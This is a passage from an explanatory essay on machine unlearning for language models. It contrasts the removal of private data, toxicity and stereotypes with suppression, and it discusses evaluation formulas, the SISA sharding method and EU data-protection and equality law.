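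The usual way of comparing models with the reference was also unreliable. It measures how closely an unlearned model's predictions match the reference's on the training sentences. Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts and found that models that did well on this test still retained a good deal of information about them. The models' loss on the rephrased facts was on average 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

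Fixed limits did no better. Yang and Yeung set limits for how well a model must remember the facts it should keep, and for how far it may drift if it relearns the forgotten ones. The retrained reference itself failed the combination of these limits and a test for leftover knowledge in 44 of the 45 cases. The limits were at fault, since even the original model usually failed them.

Some deleted facts can also be inferred from the data that remain. On a benchmark of invented authors, a model retrained without some of them had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 on the missing facts, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions, apparently because the remaining answers had a similar style. A test that required the facts to look completely unfamiliar rejected every unlearned model. Yang and Yeung describe the room for forgetting as

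headroom = loss of the retrained model on F − loss of the original model on F

This formula shows why the standard suits a phone number better than a stereotype. A model that recites Peter W.'s ten digits has a loss near zero on them, while a model that guesses has a loss of ln(10¹⁰), or about 23, so the headroom is about 23. If a developer deletes one of the 900 sentences that call a nurse "she", the headroom for that word is only about 0.0001, because the model learns almost the same thing from the other 899. Deleting all 900 creates plenty of headroom but reverses the bias.

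A common framework can still work if the developer tries to match a chosen output distribution instead of removing the knowledge entirely. For a private record such as a phone number, the target would be the distribution of a model retrained without it. For bias, it could be the original distribution with the rate of "she" for nurses adjusted to 50%, and for toxicity, a distribution in which abuse is rare except in contexts such as quotations. One algorithm could in principle be used for any of these targets. But the training data and the removal request determine the target for a phone number, whereas somebody has to choose and defend the rate for nurses, and the word "undesired" makes that choice easy to overlook.

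### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals, and that researchers often treat success at one as evidence of success at the other. Even after complete removal, a model may still output the content because it can reconstruct it or receive it in a prompt. They add that achieving either goal does not control what people do with the outputs, and that pursuing either can affect material nobody meant to target. They consider most unlearning methods for generative models to be forms of suppression.

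Which goal matters depends on the reason for the repair. Liu divides these reasons into two kinds. *Revoking access* means taking back data that a developer should no longer use, such as private or copyrighted text. *Correcting a model* means fixing its behaviour, and Liu's examples include toxicity and bias. Somebody who revokes access may want proof that the developer has complied. A correction can be useful without a formal guarantee, since people often accept models that seem safe enough in tests.

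Output tests can't prove that a correction removed knowledge from a model. Yang and Yeung took models that had learned the facts and lowered the scores they gave to the correct answers. The knowledge was intact, yet in 12 of the 45 cases the altered model passed every test based on its outputs. Inspecting the weights may not prove removal either. Liu describes research showing that two different datasets can produce the same model, so the weights alone don't prove which data the developer used.

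A developer can make removal provable by planning for it before training. In a method called SISA, the developer divides the data into N separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, leaving the record out. This proves removal because none of the resulting models was trained on the record, and it takes roughly 1/N of the compute needed to retrain them all.

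SISA would work for a phone number, though the six pages containing it might be spread over six parts. It would do nothing for the nurse stereotype, which every part would contain. Splitting very large models also tends to make them less capable, and developers can't apply the method to an existing model. Liu suggests a cheaper option, which is to collect deletion requests and act on them together when the company next retrains its model.

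Liu's division doesn't match the three harms perfectly. A person whose address appears in a chatbot's answers may care only that it stops appearing, so suppression could be enough. The writer of an abusive post might also withdraw permission to use it. But most requests about personal data concern particular records, while complaints about stereotypes rarely do.

### Measuring the damage

General tests can miss damage from any of the three repairs. Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and ability in a single score. For toxicity, it is

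score = (1 − toxicity) × (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

where accuracy comes from a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25. A model with a toxicity of 0.3 and an accuracy of 0.7 scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If a repair lowers toxicity to 0.2 and leaves accuracy alone, the score rises to 0.48. It would rise by the same amount if the model had also become much worse at writing about gay people, because the test barely covers that.

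*A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) notes that unlearning one person's data can also weaken other people's privacy. This loss of privacy would not change the model's scores on science or history questions.

Developers should add more specific tests. After removing a record, they could test whether nearby records leak and whether the model can still produce harmless facts about the same people. After reducing toxicity, they could test how the model handles dialects and quotations of abuse. After reducing bias, they could test other groups and cases where a difference between groups is correct, such as the military draft. These tests can run on the same software, but someone has to design a different set for each harm.

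### Legal duties

European law also treats the three harms differently. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still disagree about whether this right covers trained models as well as datasets. Researchers often assume that it does.

Developers bear much of the burden of proving that a model is anonymous. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) advised regulators to examine a developer's documents whenever it makes this claim. If regulators can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to anonymize the model, they may find it in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

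In its 2026 guidelines, adopted in July as a draft for consultation, the EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. It says that a developer that accidentally collects sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, should delete it from its datasets, filter the model's outputs and keep monitoring them. Unlearning is a longer-term option that could replace filters or retraining if it ever guarantees deletion. European regulators are therefore prepared to accept suppression for now, at least in some cases.

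*Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, objects that an output filter doesn't reduce the intrusion, because the data stay in the weights. The EDPB draws on a 2019 court ruling that gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data. The post replies that a search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it is gone, and that a model offers nothing comparable.

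The objection is strong for models with public weights, which anyone can run without the filter, but weaker for a chatbot that only its developer controls. Removing a search result is also suppression, since the original page stays online. The main difference is that suppression is less reliable in a model. A search engine can block a known link, but a user may be able to get a suppressed fact out of a model by rewording the question.

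The GDPR may soon change. The governments of the member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that their position would let developers process personal data for AI without consent if they have a "legitimate interest". Many already rely on this basis, but its legality has been disputed. The governments would keep the present definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position until February 2027. Under the current rules, people can object when a developer relies on legitimate interest, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

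Equal treatment is a different kind of duty. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, for example, covers areas such as employment and housing. It prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. If someone complained that a landlord's model discriminated in this way, a court would compare how the model treats different groups. The landlord couldn't answer the complaint by proving that the developer had deleted some sentences from the training data.

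The duties to protect privacy and to avoid bias can conflict, because a developer that deletes every record of people's ethnicity may be unable to test its model for ethnic bias. The EDPB accepts that a developer may process personal data to avoid bias if it states that purpose clearly and other data wouldn't be enough.

Rules on abusive content depend on what the speech is and where it appears. The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' posts to let people report illegal content and to act on the reports. Other laws define what is illegal, and most insults are lawful. The Act mainly concerns material that users post, so it is less clear how it applies to a chatbot's own replies. These duties don't require a company to remove its software's knowledge of what abuse looks like.

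Bogen and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate an unlearning method separately for each area of law. A low extraction rate is relevant to a request for erasure, but it does not show whether a landlord treats applicants equally.

### What the common name gets right

The best argument for framing bias, toxicity and privacy leakage as one problem is practical and doesn't depend on the five premises. Developers already use the same tools for all three, including LoRA, task vectors and preference training, so one team can maintain one set of software for training, testing and undoing edits. Separate teams might each fix one harm and unknowingly undo the others' work, as the increases in leakage after debiasing suggest.

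A developer could avoid some of these conflicts by making all the changes together:

minimise the damage to other abilities, subject to
extraction rate ≤ a, toxicity rate ≤ b, and |gap between groups| ≤ c

Reducing privacy leakage, toxicity and bias is one optimisation problem with three different constraints. The privacy constraint requires a list of records, the toxicity constraint requires a classifier that accounts for context, and the bias constraint requires a comparison between groups and a decision about what gap between them is right. The shared procedure can be useful even though the harms differ. Whether it would work better than separate repairs is unknown, because none of the studies described here tried it on all three.

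The three-way division sorts harms by the evidence needed to detect them, which can hide who suffers from them. Models tend to memorize unusual records, and people from small groups may have unusual names or write in less common dialects, so a model could leak their data more often than other people's. Neither an audit that only counted leaked records nor a bias test based on stereotypes would detect this inequality.

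The division can also draw attention away from what happens before training. Some online forums contain insults, stereotypes and people's home addresses, often in the same post. The EDPB suggests excluding sites whose content puts particular people or groups at risk, and leaving out such a forum could reduce all three harms. Filtering also has drawbacks, since training on some abusive text seems to make a model easier to detoxify, and crude filters remove harmless writing by minorities. But a developer who assigns each harm to a separate team after training may never consider excluding the forum.
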